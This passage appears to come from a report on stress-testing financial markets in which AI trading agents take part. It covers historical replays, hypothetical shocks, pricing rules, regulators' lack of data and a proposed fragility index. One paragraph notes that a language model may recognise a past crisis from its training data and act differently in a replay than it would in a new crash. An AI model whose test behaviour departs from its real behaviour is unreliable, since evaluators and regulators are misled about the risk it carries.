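The historical prices also reflect automated selling by investors at the time. If AI agents had replaced some of those investors, adding the agents' sales to the old prices would count part of the selling twice. The extra 8.6 points in 2020 are therefore not a reliable estimate of what would have happened.

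A replay is more useful for comparing designs, since the same simplifications affect each one. With varied risk limits, slower trading and a cap on extreme days, the extra fall in 2020 shrank from 8.6 points to 2.5. That improvement is large, although the second figure is uncertain, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Replays also suggest which kinds of crisis deserve most attention, in this case fast ones.

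Replays are also less reliable for language models, because their training data probably covers the crisis. A model that recognises March 2020 may hold on to shares it would sell in a new crash, because its training data shows that prices recovered within months. Testers could change the dates, company names and size of the price movements, but a model might still recognise the pattern. They could also use only events after the model's knowledge cutoff, as OpenAI did with software flaws, but that period may not include a severe crisis.

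### Hypothetical AI scenarios

A hypothetical scenario avoids the memory problem and can include unprecedented events, such as a faulty update to the most popular model. Kohli's test of a pessimistic model, a simple example, revealed a concentration risk that the ordinary simulations did not. As in bank stress tests, though, designers have to invent the size of the shock.

Testers could combine the two approaches. They could take the first day's price movements from a real crisis, give them to the agents that firms use, add up the agents' trades and calculate the next day's prices from the total. In the Bank of England's system-wide exercise, firms' combined actions changed the scenario once, between rounds. With AI agents, testers could update prices after every simulated day and rerun the whole simulation hundreds of times.

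Testers would still need a rule for how far a given amount of selling lowers prices, and that rule can determine the result. In Kohli's model, doubling sales normally less than doubles the fall in prices. When Kohli made the effect proportional and gave every agent a risk rule, the fall in a bad five-day period reached 10.5 per cent with agents managing 20 per cent of the market. Testers should therefore try several pricing rules, as well as several versions of the agents' instructions.

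### Regulators' lack of data

A serious objection to AI stress tests is that regulators do not know which firms use which models, or for what. Anand and colleagues argue that stress tests will miss the differences they found without systematic data on which kinds of AI firms use and how firms trained them. If a regulator assumed every fund used language models when half used Q-learning, it could badly underestimate the chance of a run.

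The Bank and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years, and the next survey is due in 2026. Tom Mutton of the Bank told the Treasury Committee that about 70 per cent of the uses firms had reported were of low importance, such as checking customers' identities. But only 34 per cent of managers felt they fully understood the models their firms used, so firms may not be able to give regulators all the details they need. The survey could also miss rapid changes between editions. The Bank also talks to firms it does not regulate, but it relies on what they choose to tell it.

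AI may influence some trades without leaving a record at any financial firm. In a survey of 938 US investors that Kohli cites, 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions. If a person asks a chatbot for advice and then places the order through an ordinary broker, the broker's records show a human customer.

Kohli proposes a method that needs less information. Each platform would add up its agents' trades, and a regulator would receive only the total for the whole market, with a little random noise to protect clients' privacy. This total, combined with public share prices and an estimate of how strongly sales move them, would give an index of fragility. In 240 simulated economies, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in later falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and the concentration of providers explained none.

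The regulator would not need to know which model each firm used, but it would need every large platform to cooperate. The index has also worked only in simulations that share most of the assumptions behind it. It measures past trading, and a single update to a popular model could change how agents trade. Firms would have to test the new version before letting it trade to find out how it would react to a crash.
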